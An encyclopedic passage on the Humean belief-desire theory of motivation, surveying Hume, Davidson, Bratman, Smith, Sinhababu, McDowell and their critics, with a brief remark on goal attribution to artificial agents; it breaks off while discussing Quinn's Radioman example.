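# Belief-desire explanations of motivation and the attribution of goals to artificial agents

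## What does it mean to explain an action by a belief and a desire?

The Humean theory of motivation holds that every action springs from a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it, and that belief alone never moves anyone to act. It is named after David Hume (1711–1776), the Scottish philosopher who gave the idea its most famous early statement in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Moral philosophers argue about the theory because, if it is true, someone who sincerely believes she ought to help a stranger will do so only if she also wants something that helping would achieve. People now often explain the behaviour of machines in a similar way, by naming a goal.

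Suppose a woman walks from her desk to the kitchen because she wants a drink of water and believes there is water there. The explanation needs both the desire and the belief. She has known all morning that the kitchen has water, but without the desire for a drink she would have stayed at her desk. If she were thirsty but didn't believe there was water in the kitchen, she would have no more reason to go there than to the garden. If she remembered a bottle in her bag, the same thirst would lead her to reach for the bag instead. Her desire and belief explain the walk even if the belief is false, for example because a plumber shut off the water an hour ago.

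Philosophers call the belief in such a pair a means-end belief, meaning a belief that doing one thing would bring about, or count as, another. "Count as" covers cases with no causal step between the two, as when someone wants to keep a promise and believes she promised to return a book today.

Some Humeans multiply the contributions of belief and desire. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defines the motivational force behind an action as the strength of the desire times the amount by which the agent expects the action to raise the chance of satisfying it. If the woman's thirst has a strength of 10 on some arbitrary scale, and she believes that going to the kitchen raises her chance of a drink from 0.1 to 0.9, the force is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The force is zero if either factor is zero.

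Beliefs and desires are both propositional attitudes, meaning stances towards a proposition, the kind of thing a that-clause expresses. The woman can believe that she will have a drink by noon, and she can also doubt it, fear it or desire it. These are different attitudes with the same content. A belief should match the world, while a desire is for the world to match it. Content matters because a belief and a desire explain an action only if their contents are suitably related. For example, her thirst and her belief that the kitchen is yellow do not together give her a reason to go there.

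### Hume on reason, Davidson on causes

In *Of the influencing motives of the will* (*Treatise* 2.3.3), Hume sets out to prove that reason alone can never move the will, and that it can never oppose a passion in directing the will. He was arguing against an old picture in which reason and passion fight for control of a person and reason ought to win. Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, traces this picture back at least to Plato's *Republic* and names the Stoics as its most prominent champions. Hume uses "passion" broadly. His examples in *Of liberty and necessity*, two sections earlier, are desire and aversion, grief and joy, hope and fear.

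Hume considers two kinds of reasoning and argues that neither moves anyone to act on its own. The first deals with abstract relations, as in arithmetic. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will settle his debts. The second traces causes and effects, but learning that one thing leads to another does not move people who care about neither. So the impulse to act, in Hume's words, "arises not from reason, but is only directed by it". He concludes that reason cannot restrain a passion either, because only a contrary impulse could do that and reason never supplies one. This is why he calls reason "the slave of the passions". He attributes the familiar experience of cool judgement mastering appetite to calm passions, desires that cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason.

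Hume's argument by elimination works only if his list of what reason can discover is complete. A philosopher who thinks that reason can also discover what is worth doing, and that this discovery can move a person, will reply that Hume has left out the case that matters.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the idea its modern form in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson holds that whenever someone acts for a reason, she has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that what she is doing is of that kind. He calls this pair her primary reason. Pro attitudes include appetites and passing whims, as well as moral views, aesthetic principles and social conventions, so far as these dispose someone to act in a certain way. They also include desires to do things the agent doesn't think worth doing.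 Davidson's example is a man who has a yen all his life to drink a can of paint but never believes it would be worth doing, even at the moment he yields. Defining pro attitudes this broadly makes the theory easier to defend but risks making it trivial.

A primary reason explains an action under some descriptions but not others. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. His wanting to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, because he had no belief linking prowlers to anything he wanted. The want is also more general than the action. He flipped the switch at a precise moment and in a particular way, but any of indefinitely many flips would have satisfied him. When someone seems to want an object, such as a gold watch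 in a shop window, that want explains why she entered the shop only because it suggests another want, such as wanting to buy the watch.

The belief and desire behind an action show what the agent saw in it, and so give at least a thin justification of it from her own point of view. Davidson argues that an explanation needs more. Suppose a woman walks from her desk to the kitchen when she is thirsty and also wants to get away from a colleague's phone call. Each desire, with its matching belief, makes sense of the walk, yet she may have gone only for the water. On Davidson's view, this is true if her thirst and her belief about the kitchen caused her to go and her wish for quiet did not. His own example is a man who exercises and wants to lose weight. We can say that he exercises because he wants to lose weight only if that desire causes him to exercise.

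According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a study of the fall and rise of causal theories of action, many of Davidson's contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes. Some objected that desires and beliefs are states, whereas a cause has to be an event. Davidson answered that the onset of a state is an event. For example, a driver's noticing that his turn is coming up is an event, and it can cause him to signal. Others pointed out that no strict law connects reasons with actions. Davidson agreed, but replied that no strict law connects rocks with broken windows either, and we can still see that a rock broke a window without knowing a law that predicts which blows will break which panes. He held that some law must cover each case, but that its terms may be those of physics or neurology.

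Davidson's paper did much to make the causal view dominant. Its positive argument is more a challenge than a proof, since it rests on the lack of any other satisfactory account of the "because". Davidson also conceded that his two conditions, the right pair of attitudes and a causal link, do not suffice to define acting for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of a man who intends to shake as a signal to his confederate. The intention makes him so nervous that he shakes, so it causes the movement he intended, but he does not shake intentionally. Philosophers still disagree about what would complete the definition.

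### Three claims that share the name "Humean"

Hume's own position is the hardest to classify. He traces desires to the prospect of pleasure or pain, and some to original instincts such as benevolence, but Davidson's account doesn't require desires to have these origins. Hume also denies that passions represent anything. On his view, a man in a rage no more refers to another object than a man who is thirsty or over five feet tall. Modern Humeans depart from him when they treat desire as a propositional attitude, with a content that beliefs can connect to. Sandis (2009), in *Hume and the debate on "motivating reasons"*, argues that none of the standard positions fits Hume, because they all assume that whatever motivates people is a reason for which they act, and he rejects that assumption.

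The psychological theory, called the Humean theory of motivation, is a claim about how minds work. Sinhababu (2018), in *Précis of Humean Nature*, defends a version in which desire drives all human motivation and practical reasoning, arguing that this best explains how people act, think and feel. Whether the theory is true depends on evidence about people, not on how an eighteenth-century text is interpreted.

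The normative theory, by contrast, concerns what people have reason to do, and holds that these reasons depend on their desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of Ronnie, who wants to dance. The fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for him to go, because it helps explain why going would get him something he wants. An obvious difficulty is that the theory seems to leave people with no reason to be moral if morality does not serve their desires. The psychological theory does not have this consequence. It allows that a miser has excellent reason to give money away, even if he will never do so without a desire that giving would satisfy. When Hume says that preferring the world's destruction to a scratched finger is "not contrary to reason", he means that a preference cannot conflict with reason because it is neither true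 nor false. This does not imply the normative theory's claim that desires give people reasons.

The word "reason" has two uses. A normative reason counts in favour of an action, and a motivating reason is one for which somebody acts. The same reason can be both. For example, a finance minister may introduce a tax on sugary drinks because it will reduce child obesity, which may also be a good reason to introduce it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which motivates her but doesn't count in favour of the tax.

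Davidson took motivating reasons to be mental states, the desire and the belief themselves. This is now a minority view. When Othello deliberates about killing Desdemona, he thinks about what she has done, not about his own beliefs. Many philosophers therefore say that the supposed fact of her infidelity motivates him, and use "explanatory reason" for the fact that he believes she was unfaithful. This revision is compatible with the Humean theory of motivation. The theory's defenders and opponents can agree that the woman's reason for going to the kitchen was that there was water there, and still disagree over whether that consideration could have moved her if she had wanted nothing.

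### Are intentions a third kind of state?

A person can intend to write a book review before opening the book. Davidson's 1963 view of intention does not fit such plans. He thought that describing the intention with which someone acts only redescribes the action in terms of its primary reason and does not refer to a separate state, but in this case there is no action yet to redescribe. He later gave up this view.

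In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) draws the stronger conclusion that intentions are a distinct kind of state, not clusters of desires and beliefs. People are "planning creatures" who decide matters in advance to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Plans can do this only if they fit together, so intentions must be consistent in a way that desires need not be. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish his paper today, knowing that he cannot do both, but it would be irrational to intend both. His later work adds that an intention settles the question of what to do. Even if he most wants to go to the library at noon, he may keep weighing it against a concert. Once he intends to go to the library, he stops weighing and starts thinking about which bus to take.

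Sinhababu replies that a desire can do all this when combined with the right beliefs. On his account, an intention is a desire combined with the beliefs that a certain situation will arise and that acting in it would help satisfy the desire, where together these would cause the action without further practical reasoning. What to do then seems settled because people usually believe they will do what they intend, and they do not plan for situations they expect not to arise. Someone who believes he will not be Pope at noon cannot intend to issue a papal bull then. Thinking about buses needs no special state either, since desires direct attention to the means of satisfying them.

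The two accounts disagree about an example of Bratman's. A player works two video games at once, one with each hand, and is rewarded for hitting either target. She knows the games are linked so that she cannot hit both targets, but each is hard to hit, so it makes sense to try for both. She meets Sinhababu's conditions for intending to hit each target, because she wants to hit each one and believes that aiming at it makes a hit more likely. Bratman objects that she would then have inconsistent intentions and be irrational. Since she plainly isn't irrational, he concludes that she is only trying to hit each target, not intending to. A Humean can respond that other considerations sometimes outweigh the demand for consistent intentions, and the example is compatible with both readings.

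Bratman's view allows that an earlier plan might keep a person doing what she planned when her present desires alone would not. It does not imply that anyone acts without desire. He counts intentions among the pro attitudes, and philosophers widely agree that whoever intends something wants it in some broad sense.

Effortful self-control is a test case for the theory, because a person who struggles to keep a resolution does not seem to herself to be doing what she most wants. Machines are a different kind of test case. Sinhababu limits his claims to human psychology and grants that engineers could build artificial intelligences whose intentions contain no beliefs or desires. This raises the question of what a machine would need in order to have a desire.

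## Why think that every action needs a desire?

Nobody doubts that people sometimes go to the kitchen because they are thirsty. The Humean theory is controversial because it extends this kind of explanation to a man who repays a debt because he thinks he ought to, and to a woman who sees the dentist to protect her teeth twenty years from now. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, divides the theory into two theses. The thesis about action is that a desire is necessary for action, and that no other mental state is necessary except a means-end belief. The thesis about reasoning is that reasoning can change a person's desires only if a desire is among its premises.

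According to the thesis about action, a desire and a matching means-end belief are enough for action, without an act of will or a judgement of duty. But someone who wants to move her hand, and moves it, may not need the belief that moving her hand is a way of moving her hand. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, finds nothing in experience to suggest that such a trivial belief plays any role, and words the theory so that a Humean can take either view.

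The thesis about reasoning covers creating a desire, removing one and changing its strength. It does not cover changes that happen without reasoning, as when a meal ends someone's hunger. Sinhababu includes this thesis because the thesis about action could be true even if Hume was wrong that reason only serves the passions. Suppose the man's belief that he ought to repay the debt could produce, by reasoning alone, a new desire to repay it. A desire would still motivate his action, but reason would have produced that desire, so Hume's claim would be false.

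Michael Smith, an Australian philosopher whose book *The Moral Problem* (1994) shaped the modern debate, considers himself a Humean but accepts only the thesis that every action needs a desire. He thinks that a belief about what one would want if one were fully rational can produce a new desire. Several of the theory's best-known opponents also grant that a desire accompanies every action and dispute only where desires come from.

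### The argument from direction of fit

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), describes a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. Suppose eggs appear on both lists but the man has bought none. The shopper's mistake is in what he did, so he can correct it by going back for eggs, while the detective's is in his record, so he corrects it by crossing the eggs out. Philosophers call this contrast direction of fit. A belief, like the detective's record, should match the world, whereas a desire, like the shopping list, calls for a change in the world when the two don't match.

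Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, built an argument on this contrast, and he restated it a year later in *Reason and Desire* (1988). It runs roughly as follows:

1. A motive is a psychological state that embodies having a goal.
2. A state that embodies having a goal has a content that the world should fit. A mismatch is a ground for changing the world, not the state.
3. A belief has a content that should fit the world. A mismatch is a ground for changing the belief.
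4. So no belief is a motive.
5. Desires are the only states whose content the world should fit.
6. So every motive is a desire.

The opening claim uses "motive" in a narrow sense. Smith points out that someone who believes that p, and that p implies q, may conclude that q. Her earlier beliefs explain the new one, but nobody would call them her motives for it. Similarly, he says, a belief might rationally give rise to a desire without being a motive for it. Smith accepts that his argument leaves open whether this ever happens. So even if every step is correct, the argument supports only the thesis about action, and a philosopher who thinks that moral beliefs create new desires can accept all of it. Philip Pettit, in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), complained that Smith had neither identified the central issue between Humeans and anti-Humeans nor settled it in the Humeans' favor.

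The contrast between beliefs and desires is also hard to state without metaphor. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith tries to do so by describing what happens when a person has a perception with the content that p is false. A belief that p tends to disappear, while a desire that p tends to remain and to dispose the person to bring p about.

*Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) gives counterexamples to Smith's test for both belief and desire. Fred sees enormous black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain, but remains sure that it will stay dry. An experienced driver sees what look like puddles on a hot road but has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but her desire for them to win disappears whenever they start losing. By Smith's test, Fred doesn't believe that it will stay dry, the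 driver doesn't believe that the road is dry, and Sue doesn't desire that the 49ers win.

One repair is to say that a belief disappears when its owner accepts the contrary appearance as accurate. But accepting it as accurate is believing it, so this would define belief in terms of belief. Another repair is to define the contrast by how beliefs and desires ought to behave. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) favours a version of this. On a simple version, a belief ought to be true, whereas nothing need be wrong with an unsatisfied desire. Sobel and Copp object that this takes for granted the difference between being true and being satisfied, which direction of fit was meant to explain.

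These objections do not show that beliefs and desires are the same, and Sobel and Copp agree that different norms apply to the two. But to rule out a belief that motivates, Smith needs more than a difference between typical beliefs and typical desires. He needs a test that sorts the unusual cases correctly, and his test goes wrong in those cases.

Desires also may not be the only states with the shopping list's direction of fit, since intentions seem to have it too. If Bratman is right that intentions are a distinct kind of state, the fifth step is false as stated, though a Humean can still reply that anyone who intends something also wants it in some sense.

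### Could one state be both a belief and a desire?

Smith's argument also assumes that no state has both directions of fit. Some philosophers think there are such states, often called "besires". Suppose a kind woman sees that a stranger needs help. On this view, a single state could both represent the stranger's need and move her to help, without a separate desire.

*Desire, disagreement, and corporate mental states* (2023) lists several defenders of such states, who disagree about what to call them. Kieran Setiya treats them as a third kind of state, while Alex Gregory identifies desires with beliefs. He thinks that to want something is to believe that one has a reason to bring it about. An obvious objection is that people often want incompatible things, such as going to a party and staying at home, without seeming to contradict themselves. Gregory replies that there can be reasons for both,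 so the two beliefs are consistent.

Temptation is harder for Gregory to explain. Avery Archer describes someone who wants to smoke while believing that she has no reason to smoke. If her desire is a belief that she has a reason to smoke, she believes a plain contradiction. Gregory can accept this, since people sometimes hold contradictory beliefs, and he thinks that beliefs can be as stubborn as desires. *Desire, disagreement, and corporate mental states* replies that a state which does not respond to evidence is not a belief. But Fred seems to believe that it will not rain despite the black clouds, and this reply would imply that he does not.

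A better objection is that motivation and judgement can vary separately. A woman who becomes depressed may still think she ought to ring her sister but lose all inclination to do so. If her judgement and her motivation were a single state, losing the inclination should change what she believes. A defender of besires can say that her belief has changed in some way she has not noticed, but the only evidence for this is that she no longer feels moved. The case is easier to explain if the belief and the desire are separate states.

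### How desire and expectation combine

Sinhababu argues that desires and means-end beliefs explain what people do, and how they feel while doing it, more simply than any rival account. He does not rely on direction of fit. His account needs a rule for when a person has several desires. In his 2009 paper, the rule is that she initiates whatever she is most motivated to do, given how strong each desire is and how likely she thinks she is to satisfy it. He says "initiate" rather than "perform" because someone who doesn't know she is paralysed can set about pushing a button and fail.

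Suppose the thirsty woman at her desk would also like a coffee from the café across the road. Her thirst has a strength of 10 and gives a force of 8 towards the kitchen, as before. Her desire for coffee has a strength of 15, but the café may have closed, so going there would raise her chance of a coffee only from 0 to 0.5. The force towards the café is 15 × 0.5 = 7.5.

She goes to the kitchen, although she wants the coffee more. If a colleague then mentions that the café stays open until six, she may put her chance of getting coffee there at 0.9. The force towards the café rises to 15 × 0.9 = 13.5, and she crosses the road instead.

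A change in belief alone has changed what she does. Humeans accept this, because on their view the belief directs a desire she already had. If she had no desire for coffee, the colleague's remark would make no difference. One weakness of the rule is that, if the only evidence for the strength of her desires is what she ends up doing, someone can choose numbers afterwards to fit any choice she makes.

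### Desires that come from deliberation

Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), distinguishes between desires that simply come over people, such as hunger, and "motivated" desires, which people arrive at by decision and after deliberation. In an example from Philippa Foot, a man goes shopping today because he will otherwise be hungry tomorrow, though he may not be hungry now. Nagel grants that the man wants to avoid hunger tomorrow, but thinks this follows trivially from the fact that the prospect of hunger moves him to shop. For Nagel, the desire is a logically necessary condition of his acting for that reason, but it need not be one of the causes, because his belief about tomorrow could be enough to move him to shop.

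Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, replies that a trivial inference to a desire does not show that the desire does nothing. If a woman has sunburn, it follows trivially that the sun has burned her, yet the sun still caused her skin to turn red. In Pigden's view, Nagel at most defeats one bad argument for the Humean theory, which infers that a desire is always at work from the fact that we can always ascribe one. This seems right, because Nagel shows that a belief might be enough to move the shopper but gives no reason here to think that it is. Pigden also shows how much others have built on Nagel's passage. Foot and John McDowell endorsed it, and Jonathan Dancy extended it to all desires while admitting that he would offer no explicit argument for his own theory.

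Nagel and another American philosopher, Christine Korsgaard, also argue that a desire for an end cannot by itself explain why someone is moved to take the means. Smith gives the example of a man who wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting in front of him is a Picasso, but does not want to buy it. None of his beliefs need be false, so his mistake seems to be one of practical reason. Smith accepts this, but points out that the man already wants a Picasso, so the example does not show that reason can supply an end.

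Finlay (2008), in *Motivation to the Means*, says more about how desiring an end motivates someone to take the means. He analyses desiring an end as being motivated to bring it about, and that motivation as mental activity aimed at bringing it about. If this is right, the explanation does not need a separate faculty of practical reason. But it becomes harder to say what has gone wrong with the man who wants a Picasso but isn't moved to take the means to get one. The closer the link between wanting an end and being moved to take the means, the more he looks like someone who does not really want a Picasso, rather than someone who wants one and is irrational.

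Stephen Darwall's *Impartial Reason* (1983) uses a detailed example to argue against the thesis about reasoning. Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town and is only vaguely aware of poverty elsewhere. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States who suffer from lung disease and low wages, and whose employers break the law to stop them forming a union. The film shocks and dismays her, and she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thinks that her awareness of the workers' suffering produced her desire to help, without any earlier desire to relieve suffering. He asks why, if she already had such a desire, she never looked into how to relieve suffering.

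Sinhababu takes her shock as evidence that she already wanted people not to suffer. People feel dismay when they learn that something they care about is going worse than they thought. The desire had been inactive because nothing in her town triggered it. He compares it with his own strong desire that his mother not be harmed, which he rarely thinks about because she is healthy and lives somewhere safe. He also imagines a viewer called Pinkerton who dislikes working-class people and enjoys seeing them humiliated. Pinkerton sees the same suffering just as vividly and looks for a job helping the employers break the union.

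Pinkerton's case shows that a vivid awareness of suffering does not move everyone in the same direction, but it does not show that the difference between him and Roberta must be a desire. Darwall could say that Roberta recognises the suffering as a reason to help and that Pinkerton fails to. Roberta's dismay is better evidence for the Humean view, but it would be stronger evidence if she had shown some sign of the desire before the film, for example by becoming upset at a photograph of a famine.

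### What the virtuous person sees

McDowell thinks that a kind person does not need an extra desire to move her, because of how she sees situations. In "Virtue and Reason", he describes her as reliably sensitive to what situations require of her, and he compares this sensitivity to a perceptual capacity. When she sees an injured man, she sees that she must help, and this is enough to move her. A Humean would divide her state into a neutral awareness that the man needs help, which a callous person could share, and a desire that people not suffer. McDowell denies that her state divides this way, and he thinks it highly implausible that kindness involves anything like hunger.

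In *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, Sinhababu (2016) compares kindness with hunger. A hungry person notices strawberries on a stall, much as a kind person notices a pedestrian with a broken leg. The hungry person becomes impatient if the queue is slow, and the kind person does too if her phone takes too long to start when she is trying to call an ambulance. Seeing ripe fruit strengthens the hunger, just as hearing the pedestrian moan strengthens the wish to help. McDowell needs desire to explain hunger, so Sinhababu argues that it is simpler to explain kindness by desire too.

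This argument from simplicity has some force, but less than Sinhababu suggests. McDowell, like everyone else, already believes in perceptions and beliefs. He gives some of them a new power but doesn't add a wholly new kind of state. Given the parallel with hunger, he still has to explain why a perception of what kindness requires should have so many of the effects of an appetite.

McDowell has a further argument, drawn from Aristotle, about courage. A self-controlled soldier weighs the danger against his duty and stands firm. For a courageous soldier, his duty "silences" the danger, so he does not see it as any reason to run away. It is hard to see how this could happen if acting well were a matter of one desire outweighing another. Sinhababu replies that people do not weigh things they know they will not get. The courageous soldier knows he is not going to run, so he doesn't consider how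 pleasant it would be to get away.

Critics have called McDowell's picture psychologically unrealistic. *Virtuous Construal* defends a version in which silencing is less widespread than people usually assume, so virtuous people need not be detached or unfeeling. This version is more believable but harder to distinguish from Sinhababu's account, since on both a courageous soldier can be afraid without treating the danger as something to weigh.

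### Judgements about reasons and about what is good

T. M. Scanlon goes further than Nagel, Darwall or McDowell and denies that people always have a desire when they act. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he says that someone has a desire, in one important sense, when the thought of something keeps occurring to her in a favourable light. A woman who must give a friend bad news has no such desire to tell him, but she does it because she sees his need to know as a reason.

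Sinhababu answers that the woman's motive is an aversion, which he counts as a kind of desire. She is averse to upsetting her friend, but more averse to leaving him uninformed. People who say they have "no desire" to do something usually mean only that nothing about it attracts them. Everyone needs aversions to explain ordinary cases, so the theory isn't introducing them just to handle this one. Someone who moves away from a cloud of bees feels anxious, not disappointed, and it would be odd to explain this by a moral belief or by an attraction to not being stung. Sinhababu adds that an aversion explains why giving the news is unpleasant. If the woman's motive were only her recognition of a reason, something else would have to explain the unpleasantness.

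Scanlon's other example is the head of a philosophy department who sets aside his own interests when he makes decisions for the department. He treats them as irrelevant instead of weighing them. On Sinhababu's account, he has a strong aversion to basing these decisions on personal interests, and he knows that it will stop him acting on them. Scanlon had anticipated this kind of answer, and objects that a desire about one's other desires is still only one more desire, with no special authority over the rest. Sinhababu replies that the aversion can stop the department head from weighing his interests because it is strong and he knows he has it, whether or not he also regards it as having authority.

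The Humean also has to explain why people who deliberate think mostly about reasons and hardly about their desires. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, draws on earlier work with Pettit to distinguish the foreground of deliberation from its background. Someone who wants to help those in need attends to the fact that a particular person needs help. Her desire stays in the background, but it explains why that fact moves her. Smith also rejects the claim that people act only for reasons that seem good to them. He says that especially perverse people are sometimes moved by considerations that they think count against what they are doing.

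In *Moral Motivation*, the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that the Humean theory looks plausible only because its defenders choose the wrong examples. Suppose someone at a station believes that the train to the airport is about to leave. She can't decide whether to board from this belief alone, because it isn't about whether reaching the airport would be good or bad. She also needs a desire. But the belief that going to the airport would be good does single out a goal. Huemer concludes that Humeans have too hastily applied a fact about descriptive beliefs to evaluative ones.

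Huemer is right that the train example cannot settle the matter. Still, a belief can identify a goal without giving anyone that goal. A man may believe that learning Greek would be good and not try to learn it, even when he has the time and money. Huemer can reply that an evaluative belief motivates only to some degree, and that other motives often outweigh it. To decide between these views, we would need a case in which someone acts on such a belief and shows no sign, other than the action itself, of caring about the outcome.

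Huemer also denies that evaluative judgements and desires have a common scale of strength, because they are different kinds of motive. If he is right, the sums about the kitchen and the café do not apply to conflicts between duty and appetite. But many people will keep a promise even if it means a dull evening, and break it to avoid losing their job. Their sense of duty seems to overcome small temptations and give way to large ones, which is easier to understand if duty and temptation can be compared in strength.

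### Is the theory true only because of how Humeans define desire?

Critics object more generally that Humeans answer every apparent case of action without desire by finding a desire, whether an aversion, an inactive concern or a desire about other desires. Huemer says that if "desire" covers appetites, emotions, concern for one's long-term interests and moral judgements, it is trivial that every intentional action comes from desire. Moral judgement would then count as a desire simply because it moves people, and the theory would have no consequences for ethics.

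Critics such as G. F. Schueler, in *Desire* (1995), charge that Humeans switch between two meanings of "desire". In a weak sense, a desire is any state that can cause action when someone also has a suitable means-end belief. The theory that every action needs a desire is then true but almost uninformative. In a stronger sense, a desire is something like a craving or a wish, and it is not obvious that every action needs one. The critics think that the theory gets its plausibility from the weak sense and its importance from the strong one. Davidson's broad category of "pro attitudes" is especially open to this charge.

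Humeans can avoid this only if they can identify a desire by something other than the action it explains. On Sinhababu's account they can, because desires also affect attention and emotion, among other things. The theory therefore makes predictions that could be false. Suppose a man stays at home to finish some work because he promised to. If an aversion to breaking his promise keeps him there, he should feel relieved when the person he promised lets him off, and uneasy when he imagines letting her down. A vivid reminder of her disappointment should make him more determined to finish. If many people kept their promises without any of these reactions, that would count against the theory.

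The thesis about reasoning predicts that people who accept the same argument will form different new desires if they wanted different things beforehand. If an argument with no premise about what anyone wants regularly gave its audience the same new desire, whatever they had cared about before, that would be strong evidence against the Humean theory. Researchers can also test the rule about strength if they can measure how much a person wants something in one setting and use the result to predict her choice in another.

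These tests are weaker than they first appear. Humeans allow that a desire can be inactive for years, as Roberta's was, and that it can move someone while causing almost no feeling. If they could appeal to such a desire whenever evidence was missing, their theory would again be empty. An inactive desire is therefore worth positing only if it has detectable effects when something triggers it, and a desire that causes little feeling only if it has other detectable effects, for instance on what the person notices.

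Sinhababu also had little systematic evidence to draw on when he developed his view. In his 2008 dissertation, he says he could find no rigorous results on when people feel pleasure or displeasure while reasoning, so he relied on the same kind of everyday observation as his opponents. His version of the theory avoids triviality, but the case for it rests largely on invented examples and people's sense of how they would react in them.

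### Smith's puzzle about moral judgement

In ethics, the Humean theory matters because it conflicts with two other attractive claims. One is cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express beliefs. The other is internalism, the view that whoever judges an action right has some motivation to do it, unless something like depression or weakness of will interferes. Sinhababu quotes an example from *The Moral Problem* that makes internalism attractive. Suppose you convince Smith that he should give to famine relief. When it is time to hand over the money, he says he knows he should give but that you have not convinced him he has any reason to. Internalism explains why his remark would be very puzzling. If he really judged that he should give, he should feel at least some pull towards giving.

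Smith presents the three views as apparently inconsistent. Sinhababu sets out the conflict more exactly. Let J mean "is a moral judgement", B "is a belief", C "can cause action by itself" and R "can cause action through reasoning whose other premises are all beliefs". Then:

- Cognitivism: ∀x (Jx → Bx)
- Internalism: ∀x (Jx → (Cx ∨ Rx))
- The Humean theory: ∀x (Bx → ¬(Cx ∨ Rx))

A moral judgement is a belief if cognitivism is true, so it cannot cause action in either way if the Humean theory is also true. But it can cause action if internalism is true. The three claims are therefore consistent only if nobody ever makes a moral judgement, which is absurd. The puzzle arises even if the Humean theory is true only of human beings, as Sinhababu holds, because cognitivism and internalism are supposed to be true of human moral judgements.

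Non-cognitivists say that moral judgements express desires or something like them. This explains why the judgements motivate, but makes moral reasoning harder to explain. For example, if arson is wrong, and its being wrong implies that getting your little brother to commit it is wrong, then getting him to commit it is wrong. This argument looks valid in the ordinary way, but ordinary validity concerns statements that can be true or false. Nagel and McDowell instead keep cognitivism and internalism and reject the Humean theory.

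Sinhababu accepts cognitivism and the Humean theory, so he must give up internalism. He can say that Smith's remark about famine relief is puzzling because nearly everyone wants to do what is right, or wants people not to starve, and so we expect a moral judgement to move them. Smith thinks this explanation makes good people look strange, because a good person cares about honesty for its own sake. He says that someone who is honest only because she wants to do whatever is right, and believes that honesty is right, has a "moral fetish". But Sinhababu's view also allows people to care about honesty for its own sake, since a person can want to be honest without deriving that desire from a general wish to do right.

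Smith tries to keep all three claims. On his view, judging an action right means forming a belief about what one would want if one were fully rational, and in a rational person this belief produces the matching desire. Every action still comes from a desire and a means-end belief, so his version of the Humean theory survives. His solution conflicts with the thesis about reasoning, because it allows a belief to create a desire without the help of an earlier desire. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, rejects the solution on other grounds. He denies that what we have reason to do is what we would want to do if we were fully rational, and he argues that Smith fails to show that someone unmoved by her own moral judgement must be irrational.

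Thirty years after the book, Smith still regards the puzzle as the central problem about the nature of morality, but he has changed part of his answer. His original solution required fully rational people to converge on the same basic desires, since otherwise what is right would vary from person to person. He now thinks his account of what makes such desires open to rational criticism was wrong, and he looks for a better one in what it is to be an agent.

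## What kind of state is a desire?

Whether every action needs a desire depends partly on what a desire is. Suppose Nora wants a cup of tea. She will probably make one. If she can't, she will feel an urge to make one, enjoy the thought of tea, keep coming back to it, and think that tea would be a good idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses this example to introduce the main theories of desire. Most of them treat one of these effects as essential and the rest as usual accompaniments. The choice of theory affects how well the Humean theory of motivation can answer the charge that it is trivial, since the less a desire requires, the easier it is to find one behind every action.

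### Dispositions to act

Most philosophers who discuss desire take it to be a disposition to act. In the simplest version, a creature desires whatever it is disposed to bring about, which would imply that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. Robert Stalnaker adds a role for belief in *Inquiry* (1984). He defines desiring an outcome as being disposed to act in ways that would help produce it if one's beliefs were true. For example, someone who wants a mango will go to the fridge if she thinks it has one, and to the shop if she thinks the fridge is empty. Michael Smith defends a similar view in *The Moral Problem* (1994).

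This theory makes it easy to see why desires explain actions. It also allows for desires that currently have no effect, since a disposition can exist without showing itself, as a sugar cube is soluble even while dry. A woman can want to visit Canada while asleep, or while a stronger desire keeps her at home. Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, adds that the theory explains why desires usually end when people think they have got what they wanted. An employee who wants to talk to her boss about a pay rise stops wanting to after the conversation, because there is nothing left for her to bring about.

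Habits are also dispositions to act, but Pineda-Oliva thinks they differ from desires in how they produce behaviour. Since childhood he has had a habit of pacing up and down whenever he answers the phone. The ringing always triggers pacing, whereas a desire to visit Canada can lead to very different behaviour depending on what he believes.

In Dennis Stampe's counterexample, a nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and this belief makes him more likely to serve that way. He is disposed to do what he thinks will produce a double fault, but he doesn't want one. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and others reply that a desire is a state whose function is to produce its own satisfaction, and the player's belief does not have this function. But a judgement that something is good might also have the function of moving people to act, so this reply does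 not show that such a judgement differs from a desire.

The theory may also leave out some desires. People seem to want things they could not bring about by acting, such as a committee deciding in their favour regardless of what they do. The theory's defenders can call these wishes rather than desires, or say that the person would act if she came to believe that acting would help.

### The man who turns on radios

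In "Putting Rationality in its Place" (1993), the American philosopher Warren Quinn imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on radios when he sees that they are off. He does not do this to hear music, the news or anything else, and he sees nothing good in a radio being on. Philosophers call this character Radioman. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, stress that he acts intentionally. He will enter a room because he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes someone has wired them to explosives. So he fits Stalnaker's definition much better than the woman who stutters does.

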